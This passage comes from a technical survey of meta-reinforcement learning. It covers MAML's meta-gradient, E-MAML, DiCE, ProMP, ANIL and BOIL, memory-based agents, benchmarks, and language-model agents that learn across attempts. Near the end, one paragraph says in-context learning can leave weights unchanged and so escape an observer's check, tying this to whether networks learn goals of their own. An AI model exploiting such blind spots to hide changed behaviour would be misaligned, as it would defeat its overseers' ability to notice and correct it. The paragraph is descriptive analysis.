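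In the bandit, the data term can be larger than the behaviour term. Suppose the agent starts at $\theta = 3$ and adapts after a single pull. Averaged over the tasks, the behaviour term is −0.011 and the data term is −0.021. Both push $\theta$ down towards the better start at 0, and the data term makes up about two thirds of their sum. Nearly all of the data term comes from task B, where one lucky pull of arm B would raise the agent's chance of choosing that arm from 5% to 99%.

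The agents in the 2017 experiments adapted quickly even though the meta-gradient left out the data term. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *ProMP* that the code computed the meta-gradient by automatic differentiation, which treated the recorded actions as fixed numbers and so ignored how they depended on the parameters that produced them.

### The 2017 experiments

The simplest of these experiments was a navigation problem in which a point has to reach a goal in a unit square. The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. Finn and colleagues meta-trained the policy to adapt in one gradient step using 20 episodes, then tested it with 40 episodes per step. The average return rose from −40.4 before adaptation to −11.7 after one step and −3.3 after two, and a third step added almost nothing.

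The harder problems used the cheetah and a three-dimensional, four-legged "ant". In one set of tasks, the robot had to run at a target speed, which went up to 3 for the ant. In the other, it had to run either forwards or backwards. The ant's direction task used 40 episodes per gradient step, and the other tasks used 20. On the direction task, the cheetah's average return rose from −50.7 to 293.2 after one gradient step, 313.5 after two and 315.7 after three.

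Across the locomotion tasks, MAML performed well within two or three steps, much better than the pretrained and random starts. Another comparison tested whether the agent needed to change its whole network, by keeping the weights fixed and adapting only a few extra numbers fed to the policy as input. This method did nearly as well as MAML on navigation, with a return of −3.2 after three steps, but its return on the cheetah's direction task stayed near −40 throughout.

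These results are good evidence that a meta-trained start can make policy gradients fast. They provide much less evidence about exploration, because the tasks are easy to identify. A point that moves anywhere in the square learns something about its distance to the goal, and a cheetah that moves at all can tell from its rewards whether it is going the right way. This probably explains why leaving out the data term did so little harm. Stadie and colleagues also object to the cheetah as a benchmark because, they say, an agent can learn it in a few gradient steps from a random start and a linear policy can solve it. In a footnote, they tell readers to stop using it.

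### E-MAML and the credit for exploration

Stadie and colleagues put the data term back because they expected it to encourage exploration, and called the result E-MAML. To test this, they built Krazy World, a family of grid worlds in which the agent has to work out the rules of each new grid. The eight types of square include some that give a reward, some that kill the agent, some that need a key and some that make it slide. The colours that mark these types can change from one grid to the next, and so can the effects of the agent's actions. An agent that heads for the first reward it finds may never discover the others.

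On 64 held-out grids, E-MAML learned fastest over the first 10 million training steps. MAML took much longer to reach a similar score. E-MAML agents also tried a larger share of the square types than any other agents in the comparison. In a second set of problems, 20-by-20 mazes, E-MAML sometimes reached the goal, whereas MAML typically learned only to avoid hitting walls. Agents with a recurrent memory did better than both in the mazes.

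There is some evidence that the data term helps, but the reason is less certain. Stadie and colleagues call it an open question whether the term works by making the agent explore. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that E-MAML learned faster on these problems and describes better exploration as the hypothesis behind it.

Rothfuss and colleagues object more specifically to how E-MAML assigns credit. It multiplies the log-probability of every early action by the same later return. With 20 episodes of 200 steps, 4,000 actions receive identical credit, although perhaps only a few of them revealed anything about the task. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is very noisy. In their experiments on six locomotion problems, E-MAML did about as well as the 2017 code, which gave early behaviour no credit.

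They propose going back to the objective that MAML has on paper. There, the inner loop follows the expected policy gradient rather than an estimate from a particular batch. With $J$ for the expected return of a policy on one task, the adapted parameters are $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, and the meta-gradient is

$$\big(I + \alpha \nabla^2 J(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J(\theta')$$

This formula has no separate data term, which is why Stadie and colleagues considered the objective incomplete. Rothfuss and colleagues reply that the credit for early behaviour is inside the Hessian. Differentiating the expected return twice gives

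$$\nabla^2 J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)^\top\big]$$

and the product of gradients on the right is there because a change in $\theta$ changes which episodes occur. In the meta-gradient, this part credits each early episode according to how well the policy gradient from that episode lines up with the gradient that improves the adapted policy. An episode that pushed the parameters in a helpful direction becomes more likely, and one that pushed them in a harmful direction becomes less likely. On this view, the theory of 2017 was sound and the mistake was in the code.

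The two objectives differ slightly, though Rothfuss and colleagues describe them as the same. In the bandit, an agent that starts at $\theta = 0$ earns 0.88 after an exact gradient step, but on average it earns 0.87 after a step based on ten pulls and only 0.74 after a step based on one. The average value of the adapted parameter is the same in all three cases, but noisy steps sometimes overshoot and sometimes fall short, and the overshoots gain less than the shortfalls lose. E-MAML's objective includes this noise, so it reflects what an agent with little data will actually earn. The expected-gradient objective leaves the noise out but shows more precisely which early episodes helped.

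### DiCE: the correct derivative and its noise

The expected-gradient objective is only useful if software can compute its Hessian correctly. REINFORCE is usually programmed through a surrogate, a formula whose derivative equals the policy gradient. Differentiating the surrogate once gives the correct result, but differentiating it again, as the MAML code did, treats the sampled returns as constants and drops the part of the Hessian that contains the product of gradients. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) set out to solve this general problem for derivatives of any order.

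In the bandit example, this gives the second derivative the wrong sign on task B. At $\theta = 3$, the true second derivative of the expected return is +0.041, because the agent tries arm B more often as $\theta$ falls and the gradient gets steeper. Differentiating the surrogate twice gives −0.002 on average. Over both tasks, the complete meta-gradient is −0.030 and the truncated one is −0.020, so the outer loop still moves in the right direction, but with a gradient that is a third too small.

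Building a new surrogate for the second derivative doesn't reliably fix the problem. Foerster and colleagues give an example in which the true second derivative is −4 and this procedure gives −2. Their own solution multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but has the right derivative. For reinforcement learning the objective is

$$J^{\text{DiCE}} = \sum_{t}\left(\prod_{t' \le t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\bot\,\pi_\theta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}\right) r_t$$

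The symbol $\bot$ means that the software uses the value of what follows but treats it as a constant when differentiating. Each ratio therefore equals 1, and its derivative is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the factor that accounts for the agent's choice of action. The ratio remains after differentiation, so differentiating again produces the next set of factors, and so on. Foerster and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates are correct on average for derivatives of every order.

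The DiCE paper tested its estimator on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated two-agent game for which the exact Hessian can be computed. With 100,000 samples, the estimated Hessian had a correlation of 0.97 with the exact one. The paper also used DiCE to train agents that anticipate how their opponent will learn, by differentiating through the opponent's next gradient steps. This has the same structure as MAML, with the opponent's learning as the inner loop. The paper did not test MAML agents.

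When Rothfuss and colleagues tested DiCE, it learned more slowly than every other method they tried, including the 2017 code with its incorrect gradient. They attribute this to noise. In the formula above, each reward is multiplied by a product over all the actions before it, and over a long episode the second derivatives of such products vary a great deal from sample to sample. An estimate that is correct on average can still require an impractical number of episodes, and on these locomotion tasks a biased gradient with less noise worked better.

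### ProMP

*ProMP*, short for proximal meta-policy search, is an attempt to keep most of the missing credit without most of the noise. Its low-variance curvature estimator replaces the long product in DiCE with a single ratio for each action:

$$J^{\text{LVC}} = \sum_{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\bot\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, G_t$$

Differentiating this once gives the ordinary policy gradient. Differentiating it twice recovers the product of gradients for each action, but drops the part of the Hessian that describes how a change in one action's probability interacts with later choices. The bandit has no later choices, so the estimator is exact there. In longer episodes it is biased, though Rothfuss and colleagues cite a result that the dropped part vanishes near a local optimum under certain conditions. They measured the standard deviation of the meta-gradient in three environments,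 and DiCE's was on average 60% higher than this estimator's.

The full algorithm adds safeguards that let the outer loop take several steps on the same data. If $\theta_o$ are the parameters that collected the episodes, ProMP maximises

$$J^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta') - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_o}, \pi_\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla J^{\text{LR}}(\theta)$$

$J^{\text{LR}}$ is the low-variance objective with the old policy $\pi_{\theta_o}$ in the denominator, which corrects for changes in the starting policy's action probabilities since data collection. It also replaces raw returns with advantages, which measure how much better an action was than expected. $J^{\text{CLIP}}$ comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and removes the incentive to change any action's probability too far. The last term, weighted by $\eta$, penalises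 the distance between the new starting policy and the old one. Without it, the starting policy could drift to states that the collected episodes barely cover.

ProMP learned faster than MAML and E-MAML in all six locomotion environments and reached higher final returns, although some curves average only three training runs. Rothfuss and colleagues also compared the estimators using the same simple outer optimiser, and the low-variance estimator again performed best. It was sometimes unstable in the cheetah environment, probably because of its bias, but ProMP's safeguards seem to have prevented this in the full algorithm.

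A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence about exploration. An agent in a square has three adaptation steps to learn to reach one of four corners, and it gets no reward until it is close to the right one. The 2017 version of MAML didn't learn a useful search and failed the task. E-MAML learned long, random paths, and its adapted policy slightly missed the target. With the low-variance estimator, the starting policy visited all four corners in turn, and the adapted policy then went to the correct one. The methods ranked as the theory predicts for this kind of task, where the starting policy's data matter most.

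*Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that ProMP's estimator is biased for every derivative beyond the first, and proposes an unbiased alternative that lets the user accept some bias to reduce noise. Other work changes the inner loop. The agent learns nothing from policy gradients when all its rewards are zero, as in the bandit when it never tries the rewarding arm. *MAME* (2019) therefore adapts with a self-supervised objective, which can provide feedback even when the reward is uninformative.

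### What drives the bias

Even with a correct Hessian, the meta-gradient can be wrong on average, according to Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They compare it with the meta-gradient of an ideal inner loop that follows exact policy gradients for $K$ steps. An agent's estimated steps lead to slightly wrong adapted parameters $\hat\theta'$. These may be right on average, but the outer gradient is a curved function of them, so its average is not the outer gradient at the average parameters. The bandit's drop from 0.88 to 0.74 has the same cause. They call this compositional bias, and bound it by

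$$\hat\Delta_C \le C_0\,\frac{(1 + \alpha c)^K - 1}{c}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ measures the noise in the inner policy gradient, $n$ is the number of episodes used for each inner step, and $c$ and $C_0$ measure how quickly the inner and outer gradients, respectively, change as the parameters move. For a single step, the bound is $C_0\,\alpha\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. It grows with the step size and the gradient noise, and halving it requires four times as many episodes. With more steps, each error shifts where the next step starts. If $\alpha c = 0.1$, the bound for ten steps is about 16 times the bound for one.

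Their bound for the whole meta-gradient also includes errors in the second derivatives:

$$\hat\Delta \le O\Big((1 + \alpha c + \hat\Delta_H)^{K-1}\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta' - \theta'\rVert + \hat\Delta_J + K - 1\big)\Big)$$

$\hat\Delta_H$ is the average error in the Hessian, and $\hat\Delta_J$ is the error in the derivative that links the outer loop's parameters to the inner gradient. (In MAML the outer loop controls the starting policy, so $\hat\Delta_J$ is also a Hessian error.) The meta-gradient multiplies one Hessian factor for each inner step, so $\hat\Delta_H$ appears inside a power, and small errors in each factor can become a large one over many steps. The bound is loose. For more than one step it stays above zero even if every estimate is perfect, so it is more useful for identifying which errors compound than for estimating how large they are.

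Liu and colleagues ran experiments on small, randomly generated problems for which they could calculate the true meta-gradient. The results support the main distinction, that collecting more episodes reduces compositional bias but doesn't correct a faulty Hessian. With the automatic differentiation of the original MAML code, collecting more episodes made the estimated meta-gradient match the true one only when they also supplied the exact Hessian. With ProMP's estimator and few episodes, an exact inner gradient and an exact Hessian each helped about equally, and both mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

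Compositional bias is an error only if the designer wants the best starting point for an inner loop with plentiful data. An agent that has only one sample at test time will take noisy gradient steps, so an outer loop that allows for that noise is optimising the right objective.

### Changing opponents and damaged robots

Al-Shedivat and colleagues consider tasks that, unlike those discussed so far, change while the agent adapts, such as playing against an opponent that is also learning. Their outer loop trains on pairs of consecutive tasks. The agent collects episodes on the first task, adapts, and is scored on the second, so the outer loop favours updates that prepare the agent for the change. The outer loop also learns the inner step sizes. After training, the agent can't replay an earlier task with its original policy, so it reuses the episodes it has and reweights them to correct for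 the difference between that policy and the ones that collected them.

"Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments" tested a MAML-based adaptation method in RoboSumo, where simulated robots compete over repeated rounds and can update their policies between them. With little experience to learn from, the meta-trained agents adapted better than agents using other adaptation methods. In a larger experiment with a mixed population, where losing agents disappeared and winners multiplied, the meta-learners were the fittest.

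A physical robot cannot collect 20 episodes each time something goes wrong. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) address this by adapting a model of the world instead of a policy. The model is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action, and a controller uses the predictions to choose actions. At each time step, the inner loop takes a gradient step on the prediction errors from the last $M$ time steps. The outer loop trains the starting parameters so that the updated model predicts the next $K$ steps well.

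Using MAML to train a predictive model avoids much of the trouble with the meta-gradient. Every time step provides a prediction error, so the inner loop doesn't have to wait for an informative reward. Meta-training uses segments of recorded experience and an ordinary supervised loss, so there is no data term to estimate. Each short segment counts as a task, so nobody has to define tasks by hand. The method assumes that conditions stay constant within a segment, which Nagabandi and colleagues consider reasonable because adaptation takes less than a second.

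In simulation, the method handled disabled joints and legs, slopes and floating platforms. Meta-training took the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of real-world experience, roughly a tenth of what reinforcement learning without such a model needs for a single task. Nagabandi and colleagues then ran it on a small legged robot, which they believe was the first use of meta-reinforcement learning on real hardware. While running, the robot adjusted to the loss of a leg, new terrain and slopes, errors in its position estimate, and a load it had to pull.

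## What a meta-trained agent has learned

MAML's inner loop can change every parameter in a network, but good results after a few gradient steps don't show how much of the network needed to change. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) considers two explanations for MAML's success. In rapid learning, the meta-initialisation makes the network unusually easy to change, so a few steps substantially alter how it represents its inputs. In feature reuse, the network already computes features that are useful for the new task, such as shapes and textures in an image, and adaptation mostly changes how it combines them.

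### Freezing the network

An image classifier's final layer, the head, chooses between classes using features from the other layers, the body. The head has to change on every new task, because the first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The open question is whether the body changes too.

Raghu and colleagues trained a network with MAML in the usual way on MiniImagenet, then prevented the inner loop from changing some of its four convolutional layers at test time. Accuracy hardly fell:

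| Layers held fixed at test time | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Adapting the body raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one image per class and by about 2 with five, so the body does learn from the extra data, but only a little.

"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" also measured directly how much each layer changes during adaptation. It used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of neurons in two layers that rise and fall together, and gives a score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Comparing each layer before and after adaptation gave scores above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the head. A second similarity measure showed the same pattern. Feature reuse was already dominant after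 10,000 of the 30,000 training iterations.

These results led to a simpler algorithm, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"). Its inner loop changes only the head, in both training and testing, while the outer loop still trains the whole network. On MiniImagenet, ANIL scored 46.7% with one image per class, compared with MAML's 46.9%, and each training iteration was 1.7 times as fast.

ANIL also worked in reinforcement learning, where the last layer turns features into actions. Its average return on the cheetah's direction task was 363.2, compared with 170.4 for MAML. On the target-speed task ANIL scored −120.9 and MAML −139.0, and the two were level on navigation. The large gap on the direction task probably exaggerates ANIL's advantage, because each average covers only three training runs and the MAML baseline looks weak. Finn and colleagues' own MAML agent had done much better on the same kind of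 task after one gradient step. A safer conclusion is that adapting the last layer is enough for these tasks. Adapting a small part of the network is not always enough, since Finn and colleagues' agent failed on the direction task when it could adapt only a few extra inputs to its policy.

In a further test, Raghu and colleagues removed the head. The network classified each new image by comparing its features with those of the labelled images, so no parameters changed. Accuracy with one labelled image per class was 48.0%, slightly above MAML's.

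The inner loop is still useful, but mostly during training. Raghu and colleagues gave the same headless test to networks that had not been trained with MAML. A body from ordinary classification training scored 39.7%, an untrained body with random weights 32.9%, and a body from multi-task training only 26.5%. The multi-task network had one shared head for tasks that use the same output for different classes, so its training labels contradicted one another. The inner loop removes this conflict by fitting the head to each task during training, which lets the outer loop learn good features.

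### Forcing the features to change

Reusing features works less well when the new task needs different ones. *BOIL* ("body only update in inner loop"; Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reversed ANIL to test whether changing the features would help. The inner loop changes the body and leaves the head fixed, while the outer loop trains both, as in MAML. Since the boundaries between classes can't move during the inner loop, the network can only learn a task by moving its features to the correct side of them.

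The table gives accuracy with five classes and five images per class. Cars is a dataset of car models, so the last two rows test adaptation to a different kind of image.

| Meta-training data | Test data | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet | MiniImagenet | 61.75% | 63.04% | 66.45% |
| Cars | Cars | 53.23% | 61.95% | 75.18% |
| MiniImagenet | Cars | 44.56% | 46.55% | 50.64% |
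| Cars | MiniImagenet | 30.64% | 35.38% | 44.51% |

BOIL does best in every row, and its advantage over MAML is larger when the network moves from cars to general images than when it stays with general images. Elsewhere, ANIL was slightly ahead on one larger dataset with a single image per class. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings suit BOIL, but say its best result still beats the other methods' best when each has settings that suit it.

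Even BOIL reuses many features, since its lower and middle layers change little during adaptation and most of the change happens in the upper part of the body. But the experiments show that meta-training does not always lead to feature reuse. MAML relies on reuse when the benchmark allows it, and a different inner loop can produce larger internal changes. The experiments all used image tasks, so they do not show whether an agent would benefit in the same way.

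### Adaptation through memory

An agent can also adapt with all its weights fixed if it has a memory. *RL²* (2016), by Yan Duan and colleagues, uses one reinforcement-learning algorithm to train another, which runs inside a recurrent network. The slow algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. The fast algorithm is whatever procedure the network has learned to carry out by updating its activations, the temporary values it carries from one step to the next.

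At each step, the network receives its last action and reward along with the new observation. Its activations carry over between episodes on the same task and reset when the task changes. Because the outer loop maximises total return across all the episodes, it favours weights that use early experience to increase later reward.

A two-armed bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0 shows how quickly an agent can adapt. An agent with memory can try one arm, stay with it if it gives 1, and otherwise switch. Over ten pulls it earns 9.5 on average. A MAML agent that starts at $\theta = 0$ and adapts after ten pulls earns 5 on average during those pulls, and about 0.87 per pull after one gradient step.

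The memory agent can adapt poorly when a task is unlike those in training. Suppose arm A now pays on 60% of pulls and arm B on 40%. If the agent still stays after a reward and switches after a zero, it will pull arm A 60% of the time and earn an average of 0.52 per pull, however long it plays. Policy gradients would, on average, keep moving the MAML agent towards arm A and a reward of 0.6 per pull. No arm in training paid on one pull and failed on the next, so the outer loop did not prepare the memory agent for this.

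On small problems, RL² performed about as well as theoretically optimal algorithms. Duan and colleagues identified the outer loop as the immediate bottleneck, and thought very long tasks might also need a better network architecture.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is a much larger memory-based learner, trained with a curriculum that selects its tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks it had not trained on. Both the agent and the humans scored higher with more trials. On most of the tasks, the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials.

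This is much stronger evidence of learned adaptation than a bandit can provide, but it has limits. The main result is a median over the tasks, which can hide individual failures. One version of the comparison rescales each type of player's scores by that type's best score, so it measures how fast they improved rather than how well they played. The test tasks were new but came from the same broad task space as the training tasks.

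### Is meta-training better than pretraining?

If MAML works mainly by reusing features, ordinary pretraining might achieve the same results with less computation. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, using tasks that differ more than the cheetah's do. They consider running forwards and backwards to be variations of one task, and think adapting to a variation is inherently easier than adapting to a new task.

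The experiments used three benchmarks. In Coinrun, a platform game, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then played 20 new ones. In RLBench, a simulated robot arm trained on ten manipulation tasks and then attempted a new one. In Atari, agents trained on up to ten video games and then played five others.

Multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning did at least as well as every meta-learner in the study and was clearly best on Coinrun. On RLBench it matched Reptile, and both learned new tasks faster than an agent that started from scratch. On Atari, training from scratch was competitive with the other methods. An agent trained on ten games with Reptile learned Assault faster than one trained from scratch but fell behind on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider, so earlier training can also hurt when the games have little in common.

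The two methods that adapted without changing their weights did worst. RL² did not improve on new Coinrun levels during 2 million steps of play. PEARL, which summarises recent experience in a vector and feeds it to the policy, started new RLBench tasks about as well as the pretrained agent but then failed to improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different from one another that the agent could always recognise its task immediately and never had to learn to use the summary. If so, the agent learned skills in meta-training but not how to use new experience to improve.

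The study is weaker evidence against MAML itself, because it used Reptile instead, which Nichol and colleagues had found brought no benefit in reinforcement learning. The agents also had far longer to adapt than the few gradient steps that MAML is designed for. Mandi and colleagues also chose tasks that an agent can identify from a single observation, whereas meta-training should help most when tasks look alike and the agent has to find out which one it faces. However, they also cite work in which fine-tuning beat MAML and RL² on Meta-World, so the result does not depend only on the choice of Reptile.

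*Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark for adaptation to distinctly new tasks. It has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The agent trains on ten tasks in the ML10 version and 45 in ML45, and is tested on five others in each. *Meta-World* concluded that the meta-learning algorithms of the time generally struggled when their training tasks were very diverse.

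Later scores are hard to compare. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that new reward functions had at some point replaced the original ones, and that papers kept comparing results from the two versions as if they were the same. On the pick-and-place task, the highest reward per step was about 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one. One multi-task method, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time on ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

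McLean and colleagues reran the main methods with both sets of rewards. With the new rewards, the best multi-task agent succeeded on 84.9% of attempts with ten tasks and 65.8% with fifty. Unlike meta-learners, those agents faced the same tasks in training and testing, and received the task's identity and the goal's position as input. On ML10 and ML45, where each agent had ten episodes to adapt, McLean and colleagues describe the overall performance as "modest". MAML with either set of rewards and RL² with the new ones did not differ statistically. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because it takes the raw rewards as input and their scale varied widely.

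MAML's success rate on new tasks was about the same whether it had trained on 10, 25 or 45 tasks, so a few dozen kinds of task don't seem to be enough for broad adaptation. Meta-learners do better on ML1, where the kind of task stays the same and only details such as the goal position change. McLean and colleagues recommend new benchmarks that fall between ML1 and those with many kinds of task.

### Language-model agents with several attempts

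A language model already has a memory in its context window, the text it can process at once. Adding a record of earlier attempts to this text can change the model's next attempt without changing its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so it does little to train the model to make its first attempt informative.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed the scoring. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three episodes on the same problem. After a failed episode, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. Both the record of the episode and the reflection go into its context. The outer loop then credits each action with later episodes as well as its own:

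$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of episode $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total return of a later episode $m$, and $N$ is the number of episodes. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was normally 0.6. If success is worth 1 and the agent fails once and then succeeds, the actions in its first episode receive a credit of 0.6. If it first succeeds in the third episode, those actions receive 0.36. In ordinary training they would receive no credit in either case.

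Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; MineSweeper, which requires deductions about hidden squares; and Webshop, a simulated shopping site. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method in their tests, by the share of problems solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Problem | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
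|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agents do worse than the GiGPO agent on the first attempt but much better by the third, the same trade-off that MAML's starting point showed in the two-task example. The GiGPO agent gains little from extra attempts. Ordinary training had made its behaviour less varied, so it tended to repeat itself, whereas LaMer's agents kept more of the original model's variety.

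LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on some unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agents trained on tasks such as cleaning and heating objects. On cooling tasks, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time and ordinary reinforcement learning 58.1%. On tasks with two objects to put away, the success rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. The results are encouraging, but cooling an object is similar to heating one, so the agents did not have to go far beyond their training.

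LaMer used as many episodes per update as ordinary training, but took about twice as long because each attempt depends on the one before, so the attempts can't all run in parallel.

In LaMer's problems, the agent receives feedback from the environment on whether it has succeeded. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, trained an agent that gets no such feedback at test time. The agent, MR-Search, answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After giving an answer, it reflects on its work, searches again and either keeps or revises the answer. In training, the outer loop scores each answer against the correct one. It then assigns credit to each attempt by comparing its score with those of the same-numbered attempts in other runs on the question, and adding the relative scores of later attempts. At test time, the agent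 has to judge its earlier answers from the documents it finds.

Across seven sets of questions, MR-Search averaged 46.0% correct with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, which trains on single attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 41.4% and 34.7%. MR-Search's lead over the best competing method, StepResearch, was smaller, at 2.6 and 3.4 percentage points. The larger model's baseline is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists Search-R1 at 43.5%.

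When Xiao and colleagues stopped crediting earlier attempts for later success, the larger model's average fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, close to that second figure for Search-R1. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning across attempts, and little from scoring every answer. MR-Search also kept improving when given more than the three attempts it trained with. Search-R1 gained only slightly from the same reflection prompts.

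In another experiment, the outer loop ignored the scores of the first two attempts, as in Beck and colleagues' objective with $K = 2$. This lowered accuracy on all seven standard sets but raised it from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a harder set that requires longer searches. Free exploration thus seems worthwhile only when a problem needs it. The experiments covered short answers and a single search tool, so they don't show how well the method would work for long reports or the open web.

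### Gradients and memory compared

An agent adapts faster through memory than through policy gradients, because each new observation can affect its next action. Policy gradients need a batch of episodes for a reliable step. They also take a lot of computation for a large model, which is why Jiang and colleagues chose reflection over gradient descent. But memory adds computation too. In MR-Search, the context grows with every attempt, and keeping only the latest attempt lowered accuracy on most of the question sets.

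Memory-based agents and MAML also differ in the data they need. A memory-based agent needs little experience on a new task, but its outer loop has to learn the whole learning procedure. MAML has gradient descent built in, so its outer loop only has to learn the initial parameters. Starting from a language model reduces how much a memory-based method has to learn, because the model can already make some use of text in its context before meta-training.

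RL²'s failure on Coinrun fits Nichol and colleagues' argument that gradient descent is the safer inner loop for unfamiliar tasks. LaMer's results on new household chores show that such failure is not inevitable, and the Adaptive Agent's results suggest the same. An agent can also try adapting through its memory first and take gradient steps if that fails. Mandi and colleagues cite evidence that gradient steps help memory-based agents on unfamiliar variations of a task.

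The two approaches also differ in how easily an observer can detect learning. A gradient step produces new weights, and an engineer can save them, compare them with the old ones, test them before use or undo the change. The weights are hard to interpret, but comparing them shows that something has changed. In RL², the weights do not change during adaptation, and the learning exists only in activations that disappear at the next reset. Someone who tested the agent once and then checked that its weights had not changed could miss a large change in behaviour. This matters for the separate question of whether a network has learned goals of its own.

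Written reflections make some of this learning readable, but not necessarily all of it. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the record of earlier episodes in LaMer's memory, without reflections, the agent still solved 69.5% of MineSweeper problems within three attempts, well above GiGPO's 55.1%. The agent can therefore learn from its history without writing down what it learned. A memory with only reflections worked best, at 80.5%, which suggests that much of what the agent needs can be written down.

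In-context adaptation is the approach used at scale in 2026. Language models routinely adjust to instructions, examples and earlier mistakes in their context while their weights stay fixed. Most of this ability comes with general training. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large models increasingly reproduce behaviour that once required specially designed methods. It is less clear how much developers of the largest models use explicit meta-training across attempts. The published LaMer and MR-Search experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues leave larger training runs to future work.

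## Learning the update rule itself

MAML's outer loop learns the starting point for gradient descent. People still set the inner loop's step size, the objective it maximizes, and the update rule that turns experience into new parameters. Later methods learn more of these in the outer loop. Al-Shedivat and colleagues already learned the inner step sizes this way, and other methods learn the discount factor, the objective or the whole update rule. In the most radical designs, a network rewrites its own weights while it runs.

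In this section, $\theta$ stands for the agent's own parameters and $\eta$ for whatever the outer loop controls.

### Tuning the return during training

A low discount factor $\gamma$ often speeds up early learning, but an agent that ignores distant rewards may settle for a poor policy. Engineers usually pick one value and keep it. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a method that adjusts $\gamma$ by gradient descent while the agent learns. The method needs no task distribution, because the outer loop runs alongside the inner loop on a single task.

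They treat a second number, $\lambda$, in the same way. Many agents learn a value function, an estimate of the expected return from each state. $\lambda$ controls how much the agent bootstraps, which means using this estimate in place of rewards it has not yet observed. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent learns only from observed rewards, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses one observed reward and then relies on the estimate.

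The agent updates its parameters on one sample of experience, $\tau$, and the outer loop tests the result on the next sample, $\tau'$:

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\frac{\partial J'(\tau', \theta', \bar\eta)}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

Here $f$ is the inner update, $\eta$ contains $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and $J'$ measures the updated policy's return. Suppose an action in the first sample led to a large reward much later. A higher $\gamma$ would have made the agent more likely to repeat that action. The meta-gradient increases $\gamma$ if, judging from the second sample, this change would raise the return, and decreases $\gamma$ if it would lower the return.

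The bar on $\bar\eta$ marks reference values that a person chooses and the outer loop can't change. Without them, the outer loop could raise its score in a game with positive rewards by counting distant rewards more heavily, even if the agent played no better.

The derivative of the new parameters has two parts:

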